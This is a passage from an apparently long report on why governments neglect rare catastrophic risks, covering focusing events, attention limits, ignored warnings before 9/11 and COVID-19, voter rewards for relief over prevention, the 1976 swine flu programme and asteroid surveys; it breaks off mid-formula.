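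The distribution can show that jumps are common, but not what caused any particular one. Its shape is consistent with limited attention, though other causes could also produce it. Wars and recessions come in bursts, so even a perfectly attentive government would sometimes make huge changes. Mixing stable programmes with volatile ones raises kurtosis, even if each programme's changes are normally distributed. Peters and Hogwood also warned that spending can change without anyone paying attention.

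American nuclear power is a well-known case, and good evidence that attention to a catastrophic risk can rise sharply without a catastrophe. In the 1950s, a small group in government and industry controlled nuclear power, and officials presented it as cheap, modern and safe. Critics then took their objections to courts, state governments and other committees of Congress. News coverage turned negative, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. All this happened before the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. However, nuclear power was a visible industry that wanted to build near people's homes, which gave opponents something to organise against that most rare dangers lack.

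### What focusing events do

Kingdon also coined the term focusing event, but he used it loosely enough to include a powerful symbol or an official's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster* (1997) so that researchers could measure it. As DeLeo and colleagues report, his definition requires that an event:

- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
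- has actual or potential harms that are concentrated on a definable area or community of interest;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public "virtually simultaneously".

The last condition matters because it gives officials and companies no time to prepare their version of what happened. Some near misses meet the second condition, since an event can reveal possible harm without causing much. Birkland preferred the term "*potential* focusing events" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. Among hurricanes of the 2010s that caused the same deaths and damage, those in the highest category got 4.6 times as much attention on Twitter as those in the lowest.

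Birkland compared four kinds of disaster in the United States and found that similar amounts of attention led to quite different discussions in Congress. The discussions depended heavily on which groups were already organised around the danger.

| Hazard | Who was organised beforehand | What tended to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Scientists and engineers who broadly agreed on the value of preparation | Discussion of research, building standards and reducing future damage |
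| Hurricanes | Few national groups pressing for prevention | Discussion mostly of relief for the places hit |
| Oil spills | Environmental groups opposed to the oil and shipping industries | Rapid mobilisation against the industry, and sometimes a new law |
| Nuclear accidents | Strong groups both for and against nuclear power | Renewed argument between two sides that barely moved |

Oil spills are the clearest example of a disaster leading to a new law. Congress had failed for years to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. The proposals and their supporters already existed, as Kingdon's account requires, and the spill ended the deadlock.

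After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power could point to the partly melted reactor core, while supporters could point to the containment building that had held. An event that both sides can cite as proof attracts much attention but settles little. DeLeo and colleagues describe a similar problem with school shootings in the United States, which fill the agenda but seldom change policy, partly because advocates flood the debate with rival explanations to crowd one another out.

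Earthquakes and hurricanes are the most useful comparison because both destroy buildings and no group lobbies in favour of either. The different responses to them suggest that experts who organise before a disaster can shift some attention from relief to prevention. But the sample is only four hazards in one country, and the experts were not randomly assigned to them. Forecasters can usually warn people about a hurricane days ahead, which may be why hurricane preparation centred on forecasts and evacuation.

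A single event is often not enough to open a policy window. Research that DeLeo and colleagues review suggests that windows tend to open after a community or its neighbours have been through several events. If so, this is a problem for the most catastrophic risks, because a country may not get a second chance to learn from them.

### Fields that have had no event

Before a disaster, advocates have only the weaker of Kingdon's ways to draw attention to a problem, indicators and feedback. Indicators of a rare danger are usually estimates, which opponents can dispute more easily than an actual event such as a tanker wreck. Specialists also tend to have few allies. The political scientist Peter May called policies on such risks "policies without publics" because hardly anyone outside the field organises to demand them.

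The attacks of September 2001 show that attention to a risk may depend little on the information available about it. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, points out that experts had already considered the risk of a major terrorist attack on the United States for some time. In his view, the attacks added little information about the risk but generated unprecedented interest in it.

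Indicators such as case counts sometimes draw official attention by themselves. DeLeo and colleagues compared quarterly data on outbreaks of new diseases with mentions of them in the Congressional Record and in New York Times stories from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. When human cases of H5N1 bird flu rose, mentions in Congress rose significantly too, although the virus never infected more than about 120 people a year. The association with newspaper coverage was too weak to distinguish from chance. Swine flu made far more people ill in 2009, but its case counts had no significant association with mentions in either source.

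Congress responded to a few dozen cases of bird flu because experts could explain what would follow if the virus began to spread easily between people. Acting on a forecast in this way is an example of anticipatory policymaking, which a later section covers. It seems to need an indicator that is already changing, such as the number of cases, and no equivalent monthly count exists for nuclear war.

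### Whether slow crises count

DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 met only part of the definition of a focusing event, although many commentators had assumed it was one. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, it affected the whole world rather than one area, and officials knew about it before the public did.

The last point is weaker than the others. China reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, The New York Times covered it on 6 January, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident management structure on 7 January. Americans who followed the news could have learned of the outbreak almost as early as many officials. But for several weeks coverage was not widespread, and they had no reason to be alarmed. DeLeo and colleagues also cite reports, however, that President Trump understood the danger early and played it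 down.

The pandemic affected the agenda as a focusing event would. As case counts rose, mentions in Congress and newspaper coverage increased greatly. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, including one that authorised $2 trillion in economic relief, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues contrast this with sudden disasters, after which officials can stop and learn. But hurricanes are sudden, and the response to them has also been mostly relief rather than prevention.

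One proposal replaces the choice between events and indicators with two scales, one for how fast the signs of a problem accumulate and one for how long its effects last. A terrorist attack is fast and short. Bird flu was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 was fast and long, and opened several opportunities for policy change in turn.

The broader definition of a focusing event describes the pandemic better than the old one does, but it drops suddenness, which explained why focusing events are powerful. When an event is sudden, everyone discovers the problem at once and nobody has an answer ready. If any crisis that dominates the agenda qualifies, then the claim that focusing events get on the agenda is true by definition. It seems more useful to keep the narrow meaning and treat pandemics as a related case.

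### Numbing and other reasons events fall flat

A newer argument is that focusing events now attract less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, whose abstract appeared in May 2026, compares Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Over the year studied for each storm, searches were significantly lower for hurricanes during and after the pandemic than for those before it. The proposed explanation is that the amount of information and misinformation around the pandemic, along with political polarisation, left people less responsive to stories about disasters.

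The decline in searches after the pandemic is interesting because competition from COVID-19 can't easily explain it. But the comparison covers only six storms per period, and hurricanes differ so much in strength and in where they land that one or two exceptional storms could determine the result. People may also have moved from Google to other sources of weather information. And search counts can't show that people have become numb to narratives, because someone who finds a story moving may never search for it. The result is a reason to study other kinds of disaster, but it isn't yet good evidence for numbing.

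Events can also fail to change minds even when many people notice them. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in September 2024. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), the hurricane did not affect people's views on climate change or their intentions to vote for politicians who wanted stricter climate policies. People have to accept a link between hurricanes and climate change to treat a hurricane as evidence about the climate, and those who doubted the link beforehand can go on doubting it.

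Lack of money may be another obstacle. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a climate disaster makes the risk more salient but also destroys output and forces the government to pay for rebuilding. Under some conditions in the model, a more extreme disaster makes policies to limit climate change less likely, because rebuilding has used up the money. This result is theoretical, and the American response to COVID-19 shows that a rich government can borrow vast sums in an emergency. The argument should apply best to poorer countries, and to prevention that is expensive and slow to produce benefits.

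### Competition for attention

Every account so far assumes that attention is scarce, but the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk made scarcity central to theirs in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They described newspapers, legislatures, courts and campaign groups as public arenas, each with a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has limited column space, for example, and a committee has limited days for hearings. The number of problems that society recognises at any time therefore depends on the space in these arenas, not on how many harmful conditions exist.

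McCombs and Shaw noted that even in 1968, a newspaper used only about 15% of the material available to it on a given day. Hilgartner and Bosk argued that problems get coverage by being dramatic, novel and easy to fit into what people already believe. A danger that experts describe in the same words every year will be hard to present as novel, however serious it is.

Whether a risk gets coverage depends partly on luck. The political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues looked at pairs of similar events of which only one set off a media storm, meaning a sudden burst of heavy coverage that lasts at least a week. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, they identified three ingredients: a dramatic event or discovery, a political and cultural setting in which the story resonates, and "oxygen", which includes free space on the news agenda. A laboratory accident might therefore become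 a national story in a quiet August but not in the week of an election.

One disaster can also draw a government's attention away from the risk of others. Birkland argues that after the attacks of September 2001, federal officials shifted their attention from natural hazards to terrorism, and from reducing damage to responding to it. They moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, although in his view the attacks gave them no reason to. Hurricane Katrina then overwhelmed the response in Louisiana in 2005, though it might have overwhelmed any agency. Birkland recognises that the attacks were not the only cause of the agency's decline, because the government had already dropped a major programme for reducing disaster damage earlier in 2001.

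### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have proposed a similar limit in individuals, called the finite pool of worry: people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change, citing research on Argentine farmers who became less concerned about political risks as their concern about the climate grew. If worry is limited in this way, raising concern about a rare catastrophe reduces concern about something else.

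The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of whether a new worry displaces older ones, because it became a huge concern within weeks. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had collapsed. Respondents even considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

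Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues used surveys and online data to test worry and attention separately. They found that attention to the pandemic displaced attention to climate change, but people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended, if anything, to become more worried about the climate as well.

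People can therefore probably keep only a limited number of risks at the front of their minds, but they can worry about more than that. This fits the polls on terrorism, in which many people still said they were worried about an attack long after they had stopped mentioning terrorism unprompted.

Advocates for one catastrophic risk therefore have little reason to fear that they are making people care less about another, but they may well be reducing the news coverage or committee time it gets. (A later section considers whether talk of AI catastrophe crowds out present harms in this way.) Nobody ran the same test on a risk that most people had only just heard of, and climate change is a poor stand-in for one. By 2020 people had been hearing about climate change for thirty years, and their views were probably settled enough to withstand a few months of reduced attention.

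## Why officials who are warned often do not prepare

Some dangers never reach the top of the policy agenda even though the government knows about them. Before the attacks of September 2001 and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had paid for studies and exercises that described the danger, sometimes in detail. Almost no members of the public named terrorism or disease as the country's most important problem at the time. Officials seldom disputed the warnings, but they gave most of their time and money to other things.

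### Warnings about terrorism before September 2001

In 1998 the US defence secretary set up a commission on national security, led by former senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican. It was one of several sources that warned of an attack on American soil.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | The Hart–Rudman Commission predicted that Americans would probably die on American soil in the next quarter-century, possibly in large numbers | The Clinton administration | Little public or official attention |
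| January 2001 | The commission proposed a new agency for homeland security | The new Bush administration and Congress | A congressman introduced a bill, and in May the president asked the vice-president to lead a separate review, which had barely begun by September |
| July 2001 | An FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools | FBI headquarters and the New York office | Managers at headquarters did not see the memo before the attacks |
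| 6 August 2001 | The CIA told the president that bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States | President Bush | Investigators found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed such an attack again before 11 September |

The 9/11 Commission also described the Justice Department's budget decisions before the attacks. On 9 May 2001 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, told Congress that protecting citizens from terrorism was one of the government's most fundamental responsibilities. The next day his department issued budget guidance that gave priority to gun crime, drugs and civil rights and did not mention counterterrorism. The FBI's acting director appealed for more counterterrorism money, and Ashcroft rejected the appeal on 10 September.

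In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission said the most important failure was one of imagination, because it doubted that leaders had understood how serious the threat was. Yet people in government had imagined much of what happened. Air-defence planners had considered that a hijacked airliner might be used as a weapon, though they assumed it would come from abroad. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, had worried about an attack by aircraft on the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta. He told the commission that the idea came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports.

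What the government lacked was a procedure for turning such ideas into work. The commission wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and it described four steps that analysts had developed after the attack on Pearl Harbor but had not applied to terrorism:

1. Think through how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Work out what signs would appear while the enemy prepared the most dangerous of these attacks.
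3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous attacks, or at least defences that would give an earlier warning.

An analyst who had followed these steps for a suicide hijacking might have listed "suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets" as a sign to watch for. The Phoenix memo would then have reached someone looking for that sign. But every scenario that gets past the first step needs staff and money, so someone still has to decide which ones matter most. The attorney general's budget shows that a danger can be given low priority even when nobody doubts it.

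### Warnings about pandemics before 2020

Since 2008, the British government has published a national risk register that rates possible emergencies by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza was consistently among the most serious. The 2017 edition estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the United Kingdom, and that other new infectious diseases could kill up to 100.

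In October 2016 about 950 officials and health workers in the United Kingdom took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and they drew up 22 detailed lessons. The government did not publish their report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy. In 2024 the official COVID-19 inquiry found that much of the follow-up work was unfinished when the disease arrived, in part because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

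The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu virus home from China, and 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, inadequate funding, and a shortage of equipment that American factories could not quickly make up.

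No government could have rebuilt its supply of masks between October 2019 and the first American case in January 2020. The British government had more than three years, so its record is harder to excuse. Officials in both countries also had some reason for confidence, since an index published that October ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for pandemic preparedness.

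The risk register is also an example of a prominent official warning that was partly wrong. The inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because planners concentrated on influenza and on coping with deaths, and gave little thought to stopping a different virus from spreading. Ministers were also not obliged to fund protection against a danger just because the register ranked it near the top.

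### What voters reward

Politicians who want to be re-elected may neglect preparation because voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this idea in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched votes in about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending over the three years before each election. They classified the spending as either relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, or preparedness, such as flood control projects.

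A simple comparison between counties would mislead, because places that often flood differ from places that don't. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself over time. In simplified form, their model for county *c* in election *t* is:

vote share = γ_c + η_t + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error

Vote share means the share won by the president's party. γ_c accounts for anything about a county that stays the same over time, and η_t accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given election. Both kinds of spending are measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

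The estimate for relief, β₂, was 0.454. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Given its margin of error, the true reward, if any, was probably below 0.07, less than a sixth of the reward for relief.

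Relief was tied to political support as well as damage. A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote at the last election received 1.8% more relief. The model adjusts for past support, but if an administration also favoured counties where it expected to gain votes, the model would overstate relief's effect on voters.

Voters rewarded direct relief payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending is also collective, so voters may have been responding to whether individuals were paid rather than to whether the money went to relief or prevention. Healy and Malhotra found less support for the idea that voters fail to credit projects that outlast a president's term, because projects that started and finished within one term earned no reward either.

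To see what this costs the country, they estimated what preparedness is worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. The calculation then has three steps:

- Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase prevented about $49.4 million of it (0.01 × 0.105 × $47 billion).
- The increase itself cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.
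- A levee lasts for longer than one cycle. Allowing for 4% interest and 6% yearly wear, the total value of a dollar comes to about $15.

The $15 figure is often quoted without its uncertainty. The published standard error gives a plausible range of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average across projects the government has funded, and the best unfunded project could be worth less. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* cites a separate 2005 study that put the benefit at $4 for each dollar spent. Even the low estimates suggest that the government was spending too little.

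From 1985 to 2004, federal spending on disaster relief averaged $3.05 billion a year, about 16 times the $195 million spent on preparedness. Federal law also encouraged states to wait. Birkland explains that a 1988 act gave them money to reduce future damage only after a disaster, and set the amount as a percentage of certain federal repair payments. In 2000, Congress created a fund for projects before disasters, but the sums were small.

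### What voters say they want

What voters reward in elections may differ from what they want. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, which puts preparedness at roughly 3% of the total.

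Bechtel and Mannino treat 48% as limited support because it is significantly below half, while Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, treat it as strong support because it is far above what the government spends. Both readings are uncertain, because an answer near 50% could reflect indifference. People with no opinion who are asked to divide a fixed sum between two options will probably split it about equally.

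In an experiment within the survey, some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million (12%) more to preparedness than respondents who did not read this. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to how people divided the money. Flood insurance records also suggest that experience alone teaches people little that lasts.

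Gilens and colleagues asked the question more directly, in surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. Before the survey mentioned prevention, respondents wrote down what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief.

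Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or for relief. Spending more on prevention raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in real elections.

The two results are compatible, because voters could favour preparedness and still fail to reward it if they don't know who provided it. The researchers told respondents about the imaginary governor's spending, but real voters seldom hear about a new drainage channel. They do see relief on the news, and sometimes receive a cheque.

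Gilens and colleagues also looked beyond surveys and found eleven general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve disaster preparedness measures. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. With so few cases, the difference amounts to less than one referendum, and some of the votes followed a disaster. Still, the results show that voters will sometimes pay for preparedness, as Texans did when they approved $800 million for flood protection.

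In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that they are wrong to expect no reward for spending on disaster prevention. That goes further than his data, because a governor described in a survey doesn't face a rival who promises lower taxes or compete with unrelated news for voters' attention. Survey support measures concern, but people think little about most disasters in quiet years, so politicians have little reason to act on that concern.

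Politicians may also misjudge or discount what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but they reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief.

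News coverage can make officials more willing to prepare. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told some local officials, chosen at random, that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase. However, that flood had already happened, and journalists have much less to photograph before a flood.

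### Why successful prevention earns little credit

Politicians can show the benefits of disaster relief more easily than those of prevention, because they can point to the people who received relief. When prevention works, no disaster occurs, and critics can argue that none would have occurred anyway.

If a programme halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one rises from 90% (0.99¹⁰) to 95% (0.995¹⁰). Ten quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the programme works, and most politicians will have left office before anyone could tell whether it does.

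In *Getting Ready for Disaster*, the political scientist Rob DeLeo made a point similar to Murphy's. Nobody could test how well officials had planned for a bird flu pandemic, because none came.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact in 1997 to help communities reduce damage from future disasters. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, nearby Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters credited the programme. The Bush administration nevertheless cancelled it that year as ineffective, and members of Congress failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland writes that supporters had no firm evidence that the programme worked because it was so new.

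Invisible benefits can't fully explain why officials fail to prepare. Gilens and colleagues point out that Americans strongly support defence spending, even though it also protects the whole country against uncertain threats, is hard to monitor and has no obvious benefit in peacetime. One difference is that armed forces and weapons manufacturers press for defence funding every year. Few organisations of comparable size depend on flood prevention, and even fewer depend on pandemic prevention.

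### Predictable surprises and the tragedy of the uncommons

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use the title phrase for events that catch an organisation unprepared even though its leaders had all the information needed to anticipate them and their consequences. Typically, the problem is getting worse, prevention has definite costs now and uncertain benefits later, and a small group gains from leaving things as they are.

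Bazerman and Watkins attribute the failure to prepare to psychological, organisational and political causes. People see their own situation as better than it is and give too little weight to the future. Organisations scatter information among departments that do not share it. Well-organised interest groups block measures that would cost them money. One of their main cases is aviation security before September 2001, which official reviews had repeatedly found weak while airlines resisted paying to improve it. Bazerman and Watkins want leaders to recognise such threats, give them priority and then mobilise people to act.

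The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that societies can't learn from experience about catastrophes that are extremely rare or that would leave nobody to learn from them. His title alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until they ruin it. Herders can see the grass disappearing, though, and some communities learn to agree on limits.

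He gives three reasons for the neglect of such risks:

- People have no memory of the event to make it seem likely, which is the availability heuristic in reverse.
- They become numb to very large numbers of victims, so a threat to a billion people does not feel a thousand times worse than a threat to a million.
- The law deters recklessness poorly when the damage would exceed anything a wrongdoer could pay, or would destroy the courts as well.

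Bazerman and Watkins argue that leaders have enough knowledge but fail to use it, so better management could fix the problem. Wiener argues that even a well-managed government would lack the experience it normally relies on, so it has to act on foresight. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophic risks, whereas Slovic's research found that the public worried more than experts about nuclear power.

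Pandemics fit the first account better. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 gave governments several chances to learn, and British officials learned from Exercise Cygnus what they lacked. A large nuclear war fits the second, because no country has been through one. A government can survive its mistakes with floods and learn from them, but it needs much more caution about a disaster that it might not survive. Wiener adds that precautions can be dangerous too, so officials should not simply prepare for the worst case they can think of.

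### Warnings that came to nothing

One objection to Bazerman and Watkins's idea of a predictable surprise is that they start with a disaster and then look back for people who predicted it. Experts issue so many warnings that someone will have predicted almost any disaster.

Knowing that something happened also makes it seem to have been more likely. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked how likely that had been beforehand, gave it 57%. An investigator who reads the Phoenix memo today can't easily ignore what the hijackers did two months after the agent wrote it.

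The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962 that American analysts had relevant signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but also had a mass of irrelevant or contradictory ones, which she called noise. In the summer of 2001, most of the specific intelligence about al-Qaeda pointed to attacks overseas.

Officials had also heard warnings about diseases that then did less harm than people feared. In 2005 a senior United Nations official said a bird flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, but no such pandemic followed. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was much milder than many had expected, and some European politicians accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating it.

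The strength of the objection depends on the warning. It is strong against the claim that someone should have acted on the Phoenix memo, which was one document among thousands. The Hart–Rudman Commission's prediction was more prominent, but it covered 25 years and did not say where or how an attack would come. It is unclear whether the agency the commission proposed would have stopped the hijackers. Birkland attributes the failure to prevent the attacks partly to poor intelligence gathering and weak immigration controls.

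The objection about hindsight is much weaker against Exercise Cygnus. It is clear without hindsight that pandemics recur, and the organisers assessed whether hospitals and local authorities could cope with one. Their answer would have been just as true if no pandemic had arrived for another fifty years.

A warning that is probably false can also be worth acting on if the expected saving is greater than the cost. Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of being right about a $100 billion disaster, and spending $1 billion would prevent 30% of the loss. The expected saving is $1.5 billion, so the government should spend the money. If it acts on twenty such warnings, it will spend $20 billion to save $30 billion on average, but nineteen of the twenty efforts will probably look wasteful.

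### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The American government once acted quickly on such a warning and suffered for it. In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled one that infected pigs, and scientists believed it was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan in March, with a budget of about $135 million.

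Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress agreed in August that the government would take on the liability. Vaccinations began in October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after receiving the vaccine. The vaccine had probably not caused the deaths, but several states suspended their programmes. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. When the government halted the programme in December, about 45 million people had received the vaccine and the virus had never spread beyond Fort Dix.

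Later research put the extra risk at about one case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases in all, a few dozen of them fatal. The new administration dismissed Sencer early in 1977. Any official who followed the story could see that a false alarm had ended a career, whereas people usually notice a failure to prepare only if the disaster comes.

The decision in March may have been reasonable even though the programme failed. Experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review for the government by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans. If a new pandemic would have been as deadly and the vaccine could prevent half the deaths, then even a 2% chance of a pandemic meant that vaccination would save 700 lives on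 average (0.02 × 0.5 × 70,000), far more than the number of people who died from its side effects.

By October, however, months had passed without an outbreak anywhere else. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 0.1%, the vaccine could be expected to save only 35 lives, about as many as it killed. Officials didn't yet know about the side effects, but they knew that the virus had not reappeared. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised them for treating the manufacture and use of the vaccine as a single decision and for setting no date to reconsider it.

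The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Sencer's agency argued against waiting because air travel might spread a virus faster than clinics could vaccinate people. That was a real risk, but a stockpile would have kept most of the protection with little danger to anyone's health. Officials could also have defended a stockpile more easily if the virus never returned.

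## When governments acted before a disaster

The 1976 swine flu vaccinations were a response to a danger that had harmed almost nobody, and other government attempts to act early have gone better. Rob DeLeo uses the term "anticipatory policymaking" for government action on a problem before it has caused serious harm. In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, he studies American debates over nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming, and disputes the common view that governments respond only to problems that are already obvious.

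### Indicators in place of events

Before a disaster, the harm isn't yet visible, so officials have to decide whether there is a problem at all, and opponents can always reply that the disaster may never happen. DeLeo (2010), in *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems*, suggested widening Birkland's concept of a focusing event to cover such dangers, with bird flu as his example. But advocates can't point to an event that hasn't happened, so often the best they have is an indicator, such as a count of infections, and a forecast based on it.

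DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, compared how American officials responded to bird flu, swine flu and Ebola, and found that the speed at which cases built up made a difference:

- When cases multiply within weeks or months, officials almost always pay attention. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 was more than 15 times as large as all earlier outbreaks combined. Few new national laws followed, however, because advocates had no time to prepare proposals and find allies.
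- When cases build up over years, officials often ignore them, as Congress largely ignored the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. If officials do take notice, they are much more likely to pass substantial laws.

Bird flu is an example of the slow kind, since small outbreaks in Southeast Asia from 2004 to 2007 gave Congress time to pass several preparedness laws. One put the health secretary in charge of the federal response to public health emergencies. Another protected vaccine manufacturers from lawsuits, a problem that had delayed the vaccine in 1976. COVID-19 fits the fast kind, since it led to emergency laws but no preventive ones.

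Three diseases in one country are not much evidence, and DeLeo warns that public health is unusual because people rarely dispute its numbers. The finding about slow indicators covers only cases that officials noticed, so advocates can't learn from it how to get officials' attention.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, had no indicator of harm because no one had identified any victims. Congress still wrote some caution into the law to promote the field that President Bush signed in December 2003. Maynard (2008) described the law when it came up for renewal. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent*, found an unresolved tension in it between getting the technology into use quickly and attending to its effects on society.

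Federal spending on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010. That is about 2.6 times as much, though *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016) reports that officials called it a tripling. The 2010 amount was still only about 5% of the $1.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology research that year. Bosso reviewed nearly 90 papers on the subject and found repeated references to the European backlash against genetically modified crops. Many promoters of nanotechnology evidently supported early attention to risk because they feared losing public acceptance.

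Regulation changed much less than research budgets did. Companies brought the new materials to market under decades-old chemical laws, and Bosso thought fundamental reform unlikely "short of a perceived crisis". Almost nobody objects to funding studies of a possible danger, so such funding is weak evidence that a government can act early.

### The search for large asteroids

Governments have spent money for almost three decades on the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though none has happened in recorded history. An asteroid a kilometre across could ruin harvests worldwide, and one that size hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. In March 1989 an asteroid some 300 metres across passed within 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. The next year Congress asked NASA to study how to find and deflect such objects.

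In 1992, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* proposed a network of telescopes that would raise the number of near-Earth asteroids discovered each month from a few to as many as a thousand. Finding nearly all the large ones would then take about 25 years instead of several centuries. *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* describes six telescopes with mirrors two to three metres wide. The telescopes would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but NASA did not build them.

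In July 1994, more than twenty fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter over about a week, leaving dark marks, some of them wider than the Earth. Because astronomers had predicted the collision a year in advance, much of the world's astronomical equipment was ready to observe it. The House of Representatives asked that year for a programme to catalogue objects more than a kilometre across. Few events could have shown the danger so clearly without harming anyone, yet NASA took four more years to commit to the programme.

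In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of these objects within ten years. That March, astronomers had announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, but they soon withdrew the warning. Two Hollywood films about impacts opened in the following months. The search used existing or modest telescopes and cost $3 million to $5 million a year. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reported that NASA was close to the goal by 2009, and Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* says that reaching it took 12 years.

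Searching does not move any asteroids, but it reduces the chance of a surprise. If *r* is the yearly rate of impacts and *f* is the share of objects whose orbits astronomers have found and shown to be safe, then:

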